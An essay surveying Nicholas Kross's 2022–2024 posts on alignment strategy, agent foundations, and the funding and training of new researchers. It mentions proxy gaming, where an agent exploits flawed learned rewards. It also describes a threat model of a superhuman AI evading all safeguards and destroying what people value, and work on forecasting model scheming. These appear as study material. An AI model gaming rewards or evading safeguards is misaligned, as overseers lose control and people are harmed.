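# Nicholas Kross on the strategy of the AI alignment field and the case for agent foundations

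## Who is Nicholas Kross, and what debate do their posts belong to?

Nicholas Kross is a software engineer who wrote a series of short posts, most of them between 2022 and 2024, about how the field of AI alignment should spend its effort. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or people at large, want. Kross has a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in mathematics. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, they describe what they do as "Theoretical AI alignment (and relevant upskilling) in my free time."

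In the summer of 2023 Kross joined the online part of John Wentworth's "stream" at SERI MATS, a training programme with roots at Stanford and Berkeley. A stream is a group of newcomers working under an established researcher. Wentworth is an independent researcher who wants to understand agency through what he calls natural abstractions, a plan he described on the AI risk podcast AXRP in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He conjectures that different minds, human or artificial, converge on the same useful summaries of the world. A machine that had to find its way through a forest would probably form something like the concept "tree", as people did, because that concept keeps the information useful to both and drops the rest. Wentworth uses the word "agent" broadly, and the interview covers examples from *E. coli* bacteria finding sugar to financial markets.

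Kross has played a small part in this theory. Their Alignment Forum profile shows a few comments and no posts. In one comment, Kross mentions a hunch that several ideas alignment researchers treat separately ("goals", "boundaries", "optimization") will turn out to be the same few mathematical objects. In *All of Nicholas Kross's Comments + Replies*, Kross says they care about mathematics because it is useful for alignment and because many otherwise clever people find it impenetrable. Both reasons reappear in what Kross later asked the field to build.

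### Where people argue about the field's strategy

Nearly all of Kross's posts appeared on LessWrong, the EA Forum or both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of very capable AI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a site about human reasoning, and it became the main public forum for alignment research. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI a top priority. Readers on both sites vote posts up or down, which gives each post a score in points and each writer a running total called karma. Votes from long-standing users count for more, so a post with 50 points may have had far fewer than 50 voters.

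Much of the writing there is about the field itself more than its research. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page collects posts on recruiting and teaching people, supporting those already in the field, and maintaining funding. Much of this comes from people who don't work at AI companies, partly because companies can settle their research priorities internally, while independent researchers, small nonprofits, students and donors have no common management and so argue about priorities in public. Funding is also a reason. Most full-time researchers without an employer live on grants, grant-makers want some evidence of ability first, and newcomers are usually advised to publish their ideas on LessWrong. As a result, the people debating what the field should fund, including Kross, are often seeking funding themselves.

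*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that far fewer people work on the problem than an outsider would guess, and that current research is not on track. If so, it matters a good deal what the next few dozen entrants choose to work on. Existing research is spread unevenly across the field's problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the difficulty of building a capable system that will let people correct it or switch it off. The debate was still active in early 2026, when a LessWrong reader praised *How hard a problem is alignment?* as a step towards reconciling Yudkowsky's pessimism with the properties of current AI, which have left some people guardedly hopeful.

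### Theory and experiment

One of the oldest disagreements in this debate is about method. Agent foundations is theoretical research that seeks exact mathematical accounts of agency, goals, optimization and abstraction, so that very capable AI can be aligned in a principled way. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page describes the subject as "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents", and adds that some people think alignment requires clearing them up while others prefer "more prosaic approaches". The main prosaic approach is to experiment on existing machine-learning systems by training a model, looking for a failure, trying a remedy and measuring the result.

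A good example of a theoretical question, from the Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page, is how a mind can improve itself. An agent that wants to build a more capable successor has to be sure that the successor, and the successor's own successors, will pursue the same goals. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because in general nobody can know exactly what something smarter than themselves would do (the forum calls this Vinge's principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge). Nor can it consult a complete model of itself, because that model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end. Any assurance must come from some general property of the design, and an answer would take the form of a definition and a proof.

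Kross asked a shorter question of the same kind in *My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model Right Now*, from late May 2023: "What's the type signature of an agent?" In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Describing an agent as something that takes in observations and returns actions is too broad, because a thermostat also fits that description. The question is what to add so that the description fits the things that worry people and no others.

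By comparison, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, includes the experimental question of whether an agent exploits flaws in the reward it is trained on. The speaker outlines a benchmark that starts with an environment whose true rewards are known. A neural network labels the same environment with its own rewards, which are roughly right but wrong in places. The agent trains only on the network's labels, and the experimenter then scores its behaviour by the true rewards. If the agent does well by the labels and badly by the true rewards, it has probably found the places where the labels are wrong, a failure known as proxy gaming. Researchers could run this experiment at the time of the talk, and another team can check the resulting number.

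The sides disagree about how much such a number shows beyond the benchmark. Someone knows the true rewards in the benchmark, but nobody would know them for a system much more capable than its makers and acting in the world at large. The theorists think a remedy tuned on today's models may not carry over to such a system. The experimenters can answer that theorists with no system to test their theory on have few ways of finding out that it is wrong. Many people see merit in both positions. In *Questions about AI that bother me* (2023), Eleni Angelou asks how one could tell that a model has picked up a different goal during training and, a few lines later, whether modelling an agent is a mathematical task at all.

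Theory had lost standing by the time Kross took it up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, had pioneered and promoted agent foundations. Then MIRI "essentially declared defeat", as Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist of the same school, put it, and many people took this to mean that any similar approach was doomed. Kosoy thinks they were wrong to conclude this, and that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations.

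Kross did not quite fit either camp. They expected future superhuman AI to be "extremely ML-based" but still chose theoretical work, a combination they knew was unusual. In their experience, people who thought machine learning would lead to advanced AI tended to find formal alignment unhelpful, while people who thought formal alignment was essential tended to think machine learning was the wrong approach.

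### The posts, April 2022 to January 2024

Kross, who had helped lead the effective altruism club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, began posting on the EA Forum in October 2021, at first mostly about effective altruism. The posts on alignment strategy began in spring 2022. The point totals here come from Kross's EA Forum profile and LessWrong's listings.

- 30 April 2022: *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* argues for working on coordination between AI companies ahead of technical safety. 43 points on the EA Forum.
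- 21 June 2022: *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* collects complaints about how the field runs. 75 points on LessWrong, 16 on the EA Forum.
- 16 March 2023: *Does EA get the "best" people?* offers hypotheses about whom the movement attracts. 4 points on the EA Forum.
- 29 April 2023: *No, You Need to Write Clearer* asks alignment writers to make themselves understood. 71 points on the EA Forum.
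- 25 May 2023: *Why I'm Not (Yet) A Full-Time Technical Alignment Researcher* sets out the obstacles to a research career. 11 points on the EA Forum.
- Late May 2023: *My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model Right Now* splits alignment into two subproblems.
- 31 May 2023: *Abstraction is Bigger than Natural Abstraction* argues that alignment needs a theory of abstraction even if Wentworth's conjecture is false. 18 points on LessWrong.
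- 16 June 2023: a question asks whether anyone's full-time job includes reading and understanding all the most promising formal alignment work. 15 points on LessWrong.
- 2 July 2023: *My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)* (2023) picks which of the two subproblems Kross should take first.
- 12 July 2023: *Alignment Megaprojects: You're Not Even Trying to Have Ideas* calls for more ambitious projects. 55 points on LessWrong.
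- 29 August 2023: a question asks what incentives affect the encouragement that would-be researchers get. 28 points on LessWrong.
- Late 2023: *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue, covers human intelligence enhancement and megaprojects.
- 21 January 2024: *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?* looks for an honest way to warn the general public. 12 points on the EA Forum, 9 on LessWrong.

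These numbers are small compared with those for writing that the whole field reads. A survey from August 2022 of what everyone in technical alignment was doing has 413 points on the fieldbuilding page. Fifty posts that LessWrong lists for 8 to 11 July 2023, just before the megaprojects post, have totals from −8 to 212, with a median of about 16. By that measure, Kross's best-received posts did well and several of the others were about average. Kross's theoretical essay drew no comments, according to LessWrong's *Abstraction* page. Kross is a minor participant, and their posts are of interest mainly because they openly, and often bluntly, state positions and frustrations that other newcomers could recognise.

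Most of the posts take between two and six minutes to read, and Kross labels many of them as provisional. *My Central Alignment Priority* has its date in the title and lists developments that would change Kross's mind, including a global pause that really constrained the leading companies and feedback that Kross's own work was doing harm. The outreach post ends by warning that Kross is "(historically) likely to be missing one or more steps of logic". The series is not a worked-out doctrine, and within thirteen months Kross went from putting governance ahead of technical work to joining the theorists.

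The first and last posts are more about people than mathematics. By April 2022, Devin Kalish, a friend and co-blogger, had persuaded Kross that an extra person would do more good in governance than in technical alignment. Yudkowsky and other pessimists say that there is too little time and that nobody has a way to get alignment research into the systems companies build. Kalish's argument was roughly that both are governance problems. Companies race partly because each expects the others to go ahead regardless, and coordination problems like this can sometimes be solved. Technical alignment is also very hard, and fewer people were working on governance. Kross imagined an outside auditor whom a company could call in before training a risky model, a tip line for worried employees, and a treaty under which companies would train nothing more powerful until they had solved specified problems.

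A commenter replied that this assumed there was a safety measure for the auditor to recommend. The commenter argued that MIRI's honest advice to OpenAI would be to stop, and that OpenAI would ignore it, as it already had. Kross answered that some of the trouble might be adversarial, but that it was worth finding out first whether people had neglected the easier routes. That is a fair reason to try, but it does not answer the objection, because a tip line does little about a danger that managers have already heard of and decided to accept.

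In the January 2024 post, Kross responded to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who doubted that a mass campaign could slow AI down except by spreading a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". Kross thought there was an honest message simple enough for people who rarely follow politics. The message was that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, and the best experts disagree about the danger. Stopping by mistake would mean an unnecessary delay, while continuing by mistake could mean human extinction, so a person with no expertise can reasonably say "stop until somebody has worked this out". Kross offered no evidence that the message would persuade anyone. They asked for a study of whether non-voters abstain because they feel uninformed, which would at least show whether such an audience exists.

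As of May 2026, Kross's EA Forum profile listed no post after that one, though they continued to comment. Kross had cited reporting on the industry's finances as a reason to think an AI crash was possible, but withdrew the forecast after the American election of November 2024 because they expected the incoming administration to go "all-in on racing for AI". In a later comment, Kross discussed the internal culture of organisations, which they thought could have given useful warning about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

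## Which part of the alignment problem did Kross want solved first, and why by theory?

In May 2023 Kross followed a tip to set aside a day or so and think AI alignment through from scratch. They admitted that reading Yudkowsky and Wentworth had biased the exercise, but they identified two subproblems. Steering is the problem of directing an AI system's thinking, goals and development at all. Target selection is the problem of what to aim a steerable AI at. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page credits Kross with the post that set out this split, the essay on abstraction published three days later, and the July post that chose between the two.

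The split follows an analogy from Yudkowsky's dialogue about people who want to send a rocket to the moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. They can build stronger engines, but they don't know which way to point the rocket at launch. In Kross's version, steering corresponds to the missing physics and target selection corresponds to the flight plan.

Kross treated target selection as one job, covering both working out what people value and putting the answer into a machine, because a capable AI could probably do either part itself. People would only have to work out what a pointer to the right values would look like, in enough detail to aim an AI at it. Kross hoped for a mathematical description of what values are, which an AI could fill in by watching people, and did not expect anyone to write out a full list of human values.

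Kross thought that solving only one subproblem would be dangerous. Their threat model at the time was an AI far smarter than any group of humans, which could get around every safeguard that didn't shape its goals. By default its goal would probably be poor, and the AI would destroy what people care about while pursuing it. Kross thought this could begin within 18 months and probably would within ten years. To show how unready the field was, they imagined a box that turns any alignment solution on a USB stick into a superhuman AI and expires after a week. If one of the leading groups got such a box, Kross did not expect humanity to outlive the week, even though many of the groups' members meant well. Solving steering alone would reduce the risk of extinction, but if people neglected the target, it would also make possible s-risks, outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale.

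### The choice of July 2023

*My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)* applies the split to how Kross should spend their own time. Kross assumed that their effort alone would shift the balance of research between the subproblems. They set aside futures in which their work changes nothing and those in which AI turns out aligned without anyone trying.

If Kross works on steering first and believes in ideas that turn out to be bad, promoting them wastes time at best, and at worst leads somebody to rely on steering that fails. If the ideas are good, an existing proposal for a target may be good enough, and implementing it quickly then leads to a good outcome. Otherwise, Kross or a group Kross trusts must either find a target or carry out a pivotal act, which means using a powerful AI to end the danger from other unsafe projects. They must do so before the steering method leaks or somebody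 else rediscovers it.

If Kross works on the target first, bad ideas could lead to a working AI aimed at something lethal. Good ideas would still leave the trusted group with steering to solve, but the post doesn't say they would have to solve it before the ideas leak. Kross doesn't explain why, but presumably a description of a good target gives a careless company nothing to build, whereas a steering method lets anyone aim a powerful AI at anything. Kross concluded that their own focus should be "solve problem 2", meaning the target. They would write down any interesting ideas about steering in private and probably not publish them quickly.

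The post contains no probabilities, though the choice depends on them. The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Say Kross has a 5% chance of solving steering and a 15% chance of solving target selection, in line with their view that steering is inherently harder. Say that, with steering solved, there is a 20% chance that an existing target will do. There is a 30% chance that a pivotal act is the way forward, and the group completes it in time in 40% of those cases. In the other 50% the group needs a new target, and finds one in time in one case out of five. The chance of a good ending once Kross has solved steering is

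0.20 + (0.30 × 0.40) + (0.50 × 0.20) = 0.42,

and the chance for the whole route is 0.05 × 0.42, or 2.1%.

The target route succeeds only if the trusted group then solves steering. If the group has a 20% chance of doing so, the route has a 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, chance of success, and Kross's choice is right. If the group has a 10% chance, the route's chance falls to 1.5%, and Kross should have started with steering. The two routes are equally likely to succeed when the group's chance is 14%.

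On these numbers, the steering route also carries a 2.9% chance (0.05 × 0.58) that a working method leaks before anyone has a good use for it. A target that nobody can yet use does no comparable harm, so someone who fears s-risks more than extinction could choose the target even if its odds of success were somewhat worse. But companies keep building AI that nobody can steer while Kross works on the target. The July post leaves this out of the comparison, although Kross expected the danger to come soon.

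### Two premises

Supposing that one person shifts the balance is a simplification, but a fairly harmless one if wasted effort is equally likely on both sides. Kross did believe that very few people mattered, writing on LessWrong that their hope depended on "something like 1-20 people" reaching high levels of intelligence, conscientiousness and caution all at once. The target also looked neglected. Kross knew of only one group putting serious effort into it, a new nonprofit called Orthogonal, so a single recruit could make a visible difference there. But an area with one group has few people to catch a mistake. Kross feared that Orthogonal might develop a goal that looked good, give it to a powerful AI on purpose, and find out too late that it was lethal.

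The other premise is that people can specify a target before they understand steering, and the rocket analogy counts against it. A flight plan is written in terms of thrust, velocity and gravity, so nobody could write one without the physics. Similarly, a target has to be in a form that the steering method can use. If researchers steer AI by editing concepts inside a neural network, a target written as an equation may be useless.

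Orthogonal's answer to this came from its founder, Tamsin Leake, who wanted a goal stated entirely in mathematics, so that its meaning would not depend on the insides of any particular AI. In outline, under her plan, called QACI (for "question-answer counterfactual interval"), the AI works out what a person would have answered, after some time to think, if they had received a different question, and chains of such answers determine what it should do. People could in principle define such a goal before they learn to steer an AI, but only if steering eventually means building an AI that pursues a mathematical expression it is given. Today's models learn their behaviour from data and feedback, and nobody knows how to make one pursue such an expression. The premise therefore holds for one kind of steering, and Kross's tree includes no estimate of how likely people are to find that kind.

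Kross went to work with the group, and thought of writing several posts, including a rough list of properties that the output of QACI's first AI should have and a comparison of the plan with the problems in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The public record soon becomes sparse, and the plan did not become one of the field's recognised lines of work. LessWrong's list of research agendas runs to November 2024, but Leake's last entry in it is from May 2023. *Theory*, a page on the website of the shallow review of AI safety research, lists nine agendas, and neither Orthogonal nor QACI is among them.

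### What would have changed the priority

Kross named five events that would reopen the question. Here is how each stood in December 2026.

- *Somebody obviously solves steering or target selection.* Kross would turn to whichever remained. Nobody has solved either. A prompt can redirect a present-day model, which is steering of a sort, but it gives no assurance about a much more capable system. Rohin Shah has said that if prompts went on working all the way to superintelligence, it would mean that alignment had not been a problem after all.
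- *A global pause really constrains the leading companies.* Kross would then lean towards steering, because there would be time for the harder problem. No such pause has happened.
- *"Cyborgism" succeeds.* This is a plan for people to work so closely with language models that they become much better researchers. Kross would drop everything, get augmented and think again. This event has come closest to happening, since AI now does a growing share of research and produces machine-checked proofs of famous theorems. Whether it has made anyone much better at alignment is less clear, because a theorist first has to know which theorem is worth proving.
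- *Some new fundamental fact turns up.* Kross would redraw the tree. Only Kross can say what counts, though their later view of the likeliest disaster looks like a candidate.
- *Feedback shows that Kross's work is unhelpful or harmful.* Kross would redraw the tree or, if the fault were serious, give up technical work. This test needed critics, and there were hardly any. LessWrong shows one comment on the July post and none on the May agenda.

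### Why theory, if future AI is machine learning?

Kross's main argument for formal theory as a method is in the abstraction essay, an entry in a contest on AI worldviews run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

In the essay, an abstraction throws away some of the information about a thing and returns the rest. Kross argued that any usable steering mechanism must do this, and described an unusable one that doesn't. Suppose a neural network stops before every change to one of its weights, describes the change in full, and waits for a human to click "yes" or "no". The human has complete information and a veto, but almost no control, because nobody can work out what each tiny change implies. Kross compared this person to a five-year-old trying to fly a 747 from the unlabelled circuits behind the cockpit controls. The procedure would also be so slow that no dangerous AI would be trained under it.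 People want something like a steering wheel, which hides nearly everything about the car and reliably turns it left.

The AI, too, must think in concepts that leave most things out, because it can't simulate the world at the level of quantum physics. Steering it then requires translating between human concepts and its own. This would be much easier if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis were true. He observes that only a small summary of any chunk of the world matters "far away" from it, and adds that science could not work as it does unless this were often true. If humans and AIs settle on the same summaries, people can use them to translate each side's concepts. If they don't, Kross argued, people have to translate directly from one set of concepts to the other, and need to understand the AI's abstractions even better. A theory of abstraction would be useful either way, both for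 predicting what an AI will do and for pointing it at a goal.

Kross raised a good objection to this themselves. Newton and Einstein found excellent abstractions without a theory of abstraction. Kross replied that without natural abstractions, we would still have to decide what to throw away, but at a different step. That is true, but it only shows that alignment needs good abstractions. The designers of the steering wheel also needed a good abstraction, and they found one without a general theory of what an abstraction is. The essay makes it plausible that the theory would help, but does not show that alignment depends on it.

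It is also in tension with the July priority. On 31 May Kross called steering the key part of alignment and recommended abstraction theory as the most promising way to achieve it. Five weeks later they put the target first and thought it safer to keep steering ideas private. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Kross also hoped to use abstraction theory to work out what human values are, which is work on the target. But a theory of how to read and redirect an AI's concepts would be what Kross feared might leak. Under the July rule, a successful sequel to the May essay might have had to stay private. Kross later listed this kind of secrecy among the things that make a research career hard.

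### Can anyone tell whether the theory is right?

The experimenters' complaint that theorists have little to test their ideas on came up again in the comments on a 2025 LessWrong post by Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations. Altair finds it hard to think of an experiment relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and current models don't show the relevant behaviour. He thinks the field has enough data but doesn't understand it well enough. He compares this to the theory of computation, which people largely worked out before they had computers.

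A commenter who described themselves as an outsider to the field objected that most mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions because they are remarkable. They argued that theories of agency can already be tested on humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and on current AI models, which are cheap to query as often as one likes. They questioned why anyone should trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it doesn't apply to either. The commenter also thought that computation might be a special case, an intuitive idea that happens to have a neat formal theory when most such ideas do not. Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory and complained of its "persistent failure" to connect idealised models with real systems.

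Altair replied that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he wants predictions about present and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check, and he would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years. That is a reasonable description of early research, but it also means that an outsider can't distinguish slow progress from none. Altair gives no date by which the lack of a testable result should count against the approach.

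One reader said they had predicted that language models, with no special training, would do fairly well at approximating an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations. They said experiments had borne this out, but called the evidence "very loose". The example shows that ideas from this tradition can produce a prediction about real models, though this one concerns how models learn and tells us little about what goals they will have.

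Wentworth answers the objection by saying that, in his experience, physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. Critics reply that physicists are good at theory partly because experiments keep correcting them. Wentworth seems to take this danger seriously. According to the outsider who answered Altair, Wentworth once described theory running ahead of practice as a potential red flag, and later tried and failed to build a practical product from his ideas.

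David Manheim also defends mathematical work, and his case doesn't depend on quick feedback. He was responding to Yudkowsky's view that too little time remains for agent foundations to matter much. Manheim points out that much experimental safety research studies problems that theorists identified years earlier. He also argues that regulation might allow more time than technical forecasts suggest, and that methods that work on human-level AI may fail on something far smarter. Theory is also cheap, and people who are good at it often wouldn't be good at machine learning. These points support funding some theory even if it is unlikely to succeed, but they don't help anyone tell a good theory from a bad one. Manheim adds that mathematical work is among the least likely to speed up AI. One reader was less sure, and said they had kept several ideas to themselves for over a year because they seemed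 too close to making AI more capable. Kross's leak problem therefore arises even in the kind of research that is supposed to be safest from it.

The disagreement comes down to what sort of thing agency is. If it resembles computation, a few people might find the right definitions through theory, but if it is more like an ecosystem or an economy, they will need to observe many cases first. Nobody has settled this, and Kross's case for theory depends on the answer as much as Altair's does.

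Agent foundations remains small but active. *Theory* lists 65 papers across nine agendas, including ten under agent foundations and ten under natural abstractions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is also interested in theory, but of a different kind. It wants a theory of training that could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, so that developers can step in before it does harm. Researchers can test a theory like that on the next model they train, which makes it much easier to defend than Altair's.

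David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, proposed one of the best-known formal plans, an architecture for using AI safely in a world that coordinates to make everyone adopt it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, from July 2026, reports that he now considers this coordination out of reach. He expects both rogue and aligned AIs, and wants formal tools so that the aligned ones can prove things to each other and band together. His optimism rests partly on the idea that goodness may be a natural abstraction, which Gabriel Alfour sharply disputed in a dialogue with him. If davidad is right, Kross's two subproblems nearly merge, because finding the target would mean finding a concept that capable AIs already have. One reason for doubt is that entropy is about as universal as concepts get, yet for nearly all of history no human had a formal version of it.

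### A different disaster

Kross's view of the danger also changed. In May 2023 they had rated seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as "worrying" sources of catastrophe, though Kross believed that most of the companies cared about the risk at least somewhat. Kross rated the American and Chinese governments as "not much, but could". At that time, Kross thought the danger was mainly that well-meaning people would build something they could not control.

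In a later comment, Kross described a different main scenario, in which somebody does get an AI under control, powerful people use it to prop themselves up, and the world gets worse until AI becomes uncontrollably bad. Kross said that a lasting dictatorship, in which human rulers use weaker AI for surveillance, was a separate danger that also mattered.

The new scenario fits one part of the July reasoning very well. Kross had feared what would happen if a steering method reached people they did not trust, and here such people have one from the start. But the scenario weakens the case for working on the target first. An excellent specification of what AI should aim at is of little use if the people who control the AI prefer their own aims, and Orthogonal could not have made them adopt it. Steering still matters, since control eventually fails in this scenario, but the earlier danger comes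 from who holds power over AI and what can restrain them. That is much closer to the governance work Kross had recommended in April 2022 than to anything in the decision tree.

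## What did Kross think keeps capable people out of alignment research?

In May 2023, six days before the abstraction essay, Kross published a numbered list of reasons why they were not doing technical alignment research full-time. The first few concerned funding. Kross had to pay for rent and food, so they needed a grant or a salary to do research full-time. Anyone offering either wants evidence beforehand that the applicant knows what they are doing, and that evidence has to be legible, meaning easy for an outsider to verify. The usual way to produce it is to publish ideas on LessWrong and respond to other people's until, as Kross put it, "eventually it's enough, I assume."

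But some good ideas may be unsafe to publish, because an idea for aligning today's systems may also help somebody build more capable ones. Such an idea is an exfohazard, information that does harm when it spreads beyond the people who hold it. Kross was working from Wentworth's ideas about abstraction and thought that anything good they came up with might be an exfohazard. They concluded that "legibility and security conflict at least some of the time".

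Kross then looked for evidence of ability other than ideas. A new machine-learning algorithm would show skill, but it might speed up AI. Public notes on a lot of technical reading would be safe, but would mostly show that the writer is conscientious. Another technical project would take time that should perhaps go to original research, especially if dangerous AI is only a few years away. Getting rich first takes longer still, and Kross had already spent "an embarrassingly long time" trying in their spare time.

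Kross also believed that nobody measures the skills Kross was best at, such as learning quickly and coming up with ideas. They wished for something like Human Benchmark, a website of short mental tests, for the kinds of thinking that alignment needs. On paper, they had a computer science degree, a high SAT math score and some experience with machine-learning software, none of which looked like the world-class record that MIRI and OpenAI seemed to want.

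Some of this is particular to Kross. They had limited energy after a day job, and they wanted a partner who knew more formal mathematics and could help with the writing. Asked by themselves whether this meant wanting somebody else to do the work, they answered, "A little, sure!" Other people also have trouble proving their ability. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes people who are capable "but unassessably so", and notes that nobody can write "I read Less Wrong a lot" on an application. The disadvantage builds up, because someone who just misses a prestigious place has less to show at the next stage.

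The conflict with secrecy is narrower than Kross made it sound. It affects only people whose ideas are good enough to be dangerous, and Wentworth was discussing the theory behind Kross's ideas in public. Kross also didn't consider that people could avoid the conflict by showing grant-makers unpublished documents. But a busy grant-maker has little reason to open one from a stranger, and people post publicly partly to earn grant-makers' attention.

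Kross lists no rejected applications, and had just got into the online part of Wentworth's stream, so their evidence had been good enough for at least one selection process. They took hope from Tamsin Leake, who had very quickly gone from making independent games to running a grant-funded nonprofit. Kross hoped to be full-time within a year or two.

### Who can afford to learn

A year earlier, in *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field*, Kross had complained about money and asked how people were supposed to become good enough for MIRI to hire them. Existing groups were small and selective, Kross thought academia was full of problems, and getting a grant required a lot of unpaid study first. Some people, including Kross, took career and financial risks in the hope of becoming secure enough to work on alignment. More cautious people worked a normal job for years to save up,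 or decided they weren't good enough. Kross thought this was a bad way to select people, because the field should want cautious people.

Kross's remedy was paid, full-time training outside universities for people who couldn't easily demonstrate their ability. The organizers would test for whatever they couldn't teach, perhaps with IQ tests, and teach the rest.

Much of the list is about MIRI. For a decade it had been the default place to donate or apply, but it kept much of its work secret and, as far as Kross knew, had published no thorough account of why its approaches failed. This left outsiders at risk of repeating its mistakes or trusting it blindly. Kross thought newer groups such as Redwood and Anthropic shared one broad approach, and wanted many unrelated theories, as physics has for quantum mechanics. Kross also suspected that people held back odd ideas because they assumed MIRI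 had already tried them, and modest ones because they thought only a breakthrough on the scale of Einstein's counted. Kross suggested using more bullet points, so that people who think better than they write could contribute, and holding a closed-door annual conference. The conference would also have helped with the later dilemma, since researchers there could judge ideas that nobody should publish.

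A commenter on the EA Forum said Kross was "wildly underestimating" how easily a competent beginner could get money to learn. Kross replied "Big if true" and said they were working towards the day when they could fully concede the point. Readers of the LessWrong copy mentioned CEEALAR, which offered free food and accommodation with a moderate stipend, and said many funders might make small grants to people with few accomplishments. One asked whether Kross had ever applied for money to work on alignment full-time, but nobody in the thread answered. If Kross had not applied, they were guessing at how strict the funders were.

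### What funders look for

In *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, the dialogue from late 2023, Kross argued that funders were selecting for the wrong quality. The other speaker had suggested that newcomers could live cheaply in the San Francisco Bay Area, perhaps in capsule hotels, while others evaluated their talent. Kross objected to adding hardships. In Kross's view, it is good for Newton to work through the mathematics of his time and for Einstein to think strategically about which research is promising, but bad if Newton has to make his own ink and notebooks or Einstein has to manage the observatory that tests relativity.

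Kross thought the community had noticed that many of its members were bad at organising themselves, and had wrongly concluded that the scientists who matter would be good at it. On that view, the field didn't need to recruit or train anyone, because the right people would find their own way in. Kross later joked that a MIRI fellow of the 2030s, with staff to do the laundry, makes three breakthroughs a week, while the Yudkowsky of the 2010s, who had to found a movement to support himself, made one a decade.

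Kross gave no example of a funder turning down a talented but disorganised scientist. However, the Long-Term Future Fund's March 2024 recommendations describe a grant where self-management counted in the applicant's favour. The applicant had a perfect grade average at Stanford, had done difficult alignment internships and had started a student group. The fund's managers preferred the applicant to MATS graduates who were near the borderline for funding, because they considered the applicant more self-motivated and better at finding a direction independently. Some managers doubted the proposed research, but they didn't think this was critical for a grant meant to build skills.

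The managers had reason to care whether people could organise themselves, because someone working alone on a grant has no supervisor and may waste the money if they can't. That is an argument for providing some organisational support along with the money, which is roughly what Kross wanted. MATS now gives each fellow a dedicated research manager.

### Writing that strangers can follow

In *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, from April 2023, Kross argued that alignment writers couldn't rely on shared assumptions, because the field had no textbook that everyone accepted. A biologist can tell a newcomer to read about genetics and evolution, but alignment researchers disagree about the basics. Kross therefore told them to write down every step, define their assumptions, draw diagrams and explain the same idea in several ways. A post had annoyed Kross by accusing Yudkowsky of doing something obviously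 bad and explaining what it was only in a reply in the comments.

Readers pointed out that clear writing takes a lot of work. A researcher can often save time by writing only for people who accept the same premises, even if others can't follow. On 2 May Kross added a note agreeing that clarity matters less within small groups like that and admitting that the post was unclear in places. A reader who taught first-year college students had found it hard to get through and rewrote one section in plainer words. Another argued that clear writing for outsiders usually has to be shorter.

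In October Kross made a second correction, more relevant to newcomers, because the post had left no room for half-formed ideas. The year before, Kross had wanted to make it easier to share rough ideas, but the April 2023 advice made it harder. In the new note, Kross suggested posting to a chat server, labelling a post "Half-Baked Idea", or sending a private document to a trusted friend. Newcomers who have such a friend can also use the private document for an idea that may be dangerous.

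### The case for a filter

In the summer of 2022 Wentworth was training about a dozen people at MATS. His *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) responds to people who wanted to fund nearly everyone interested in alignment, just as a venture capitalist who can't predict the winners makes many unrelated bets. Wentworth objected that bets on newcomers are correlated. He guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. This also counts against Kross's hope for many different theories, because many beginners may produce the same few.

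Kross accepted the argument and commented that Wentworth's post had changed their mind. They linked to it in their own list to explain why "just fund randos" was not the solution. At a conference, someone had taken Kross through an exercise in anticipating Wentworth's criticisms, and Kross had realised that their own research ideas were really research topics.

Wentworth still wanted to pay beginners, specifically to get through the early stage faster. He thought his course had saved the median participant about three years, though he called this impression very tentative and was judging his own students. If he was even roughly right, his argument supports the paid training Kross had asked for.

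Wentworth's example also shows why there was so little training. A reader suggested that expanding the training would do more good than Wentworth's own research. Wentworth still put his research first and hoped to pass most of the training work to other people. An established researcher's time is hard to replace, and time spent on one beginner is taken from research or from other beginners.

Letting in too many people also has drawbacks. If most of a field's work is useless, its members may start to judge success by standards that suit useless work. The pipeline interviews include the rather harsh suggestion that people funded under a lower bar should work from home or in a separate office, so that they don't make the community worse.

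David Manheim commented under Wentworth's post that anyone "at all promising" who wanted to work on alignment full-time and was willing to learn could already get funding for at least a few months. Another reader asked how he would define "at all promising". Nobody replied, though Kross's complaint depends on that definition.

### Entry routes in 2025 and 2026

Much more paid training is now available. By early 2026 MATS had taken 446 fellows in four years, with more than 100 mentors, and that year it began running three fellowships a year. Fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months.

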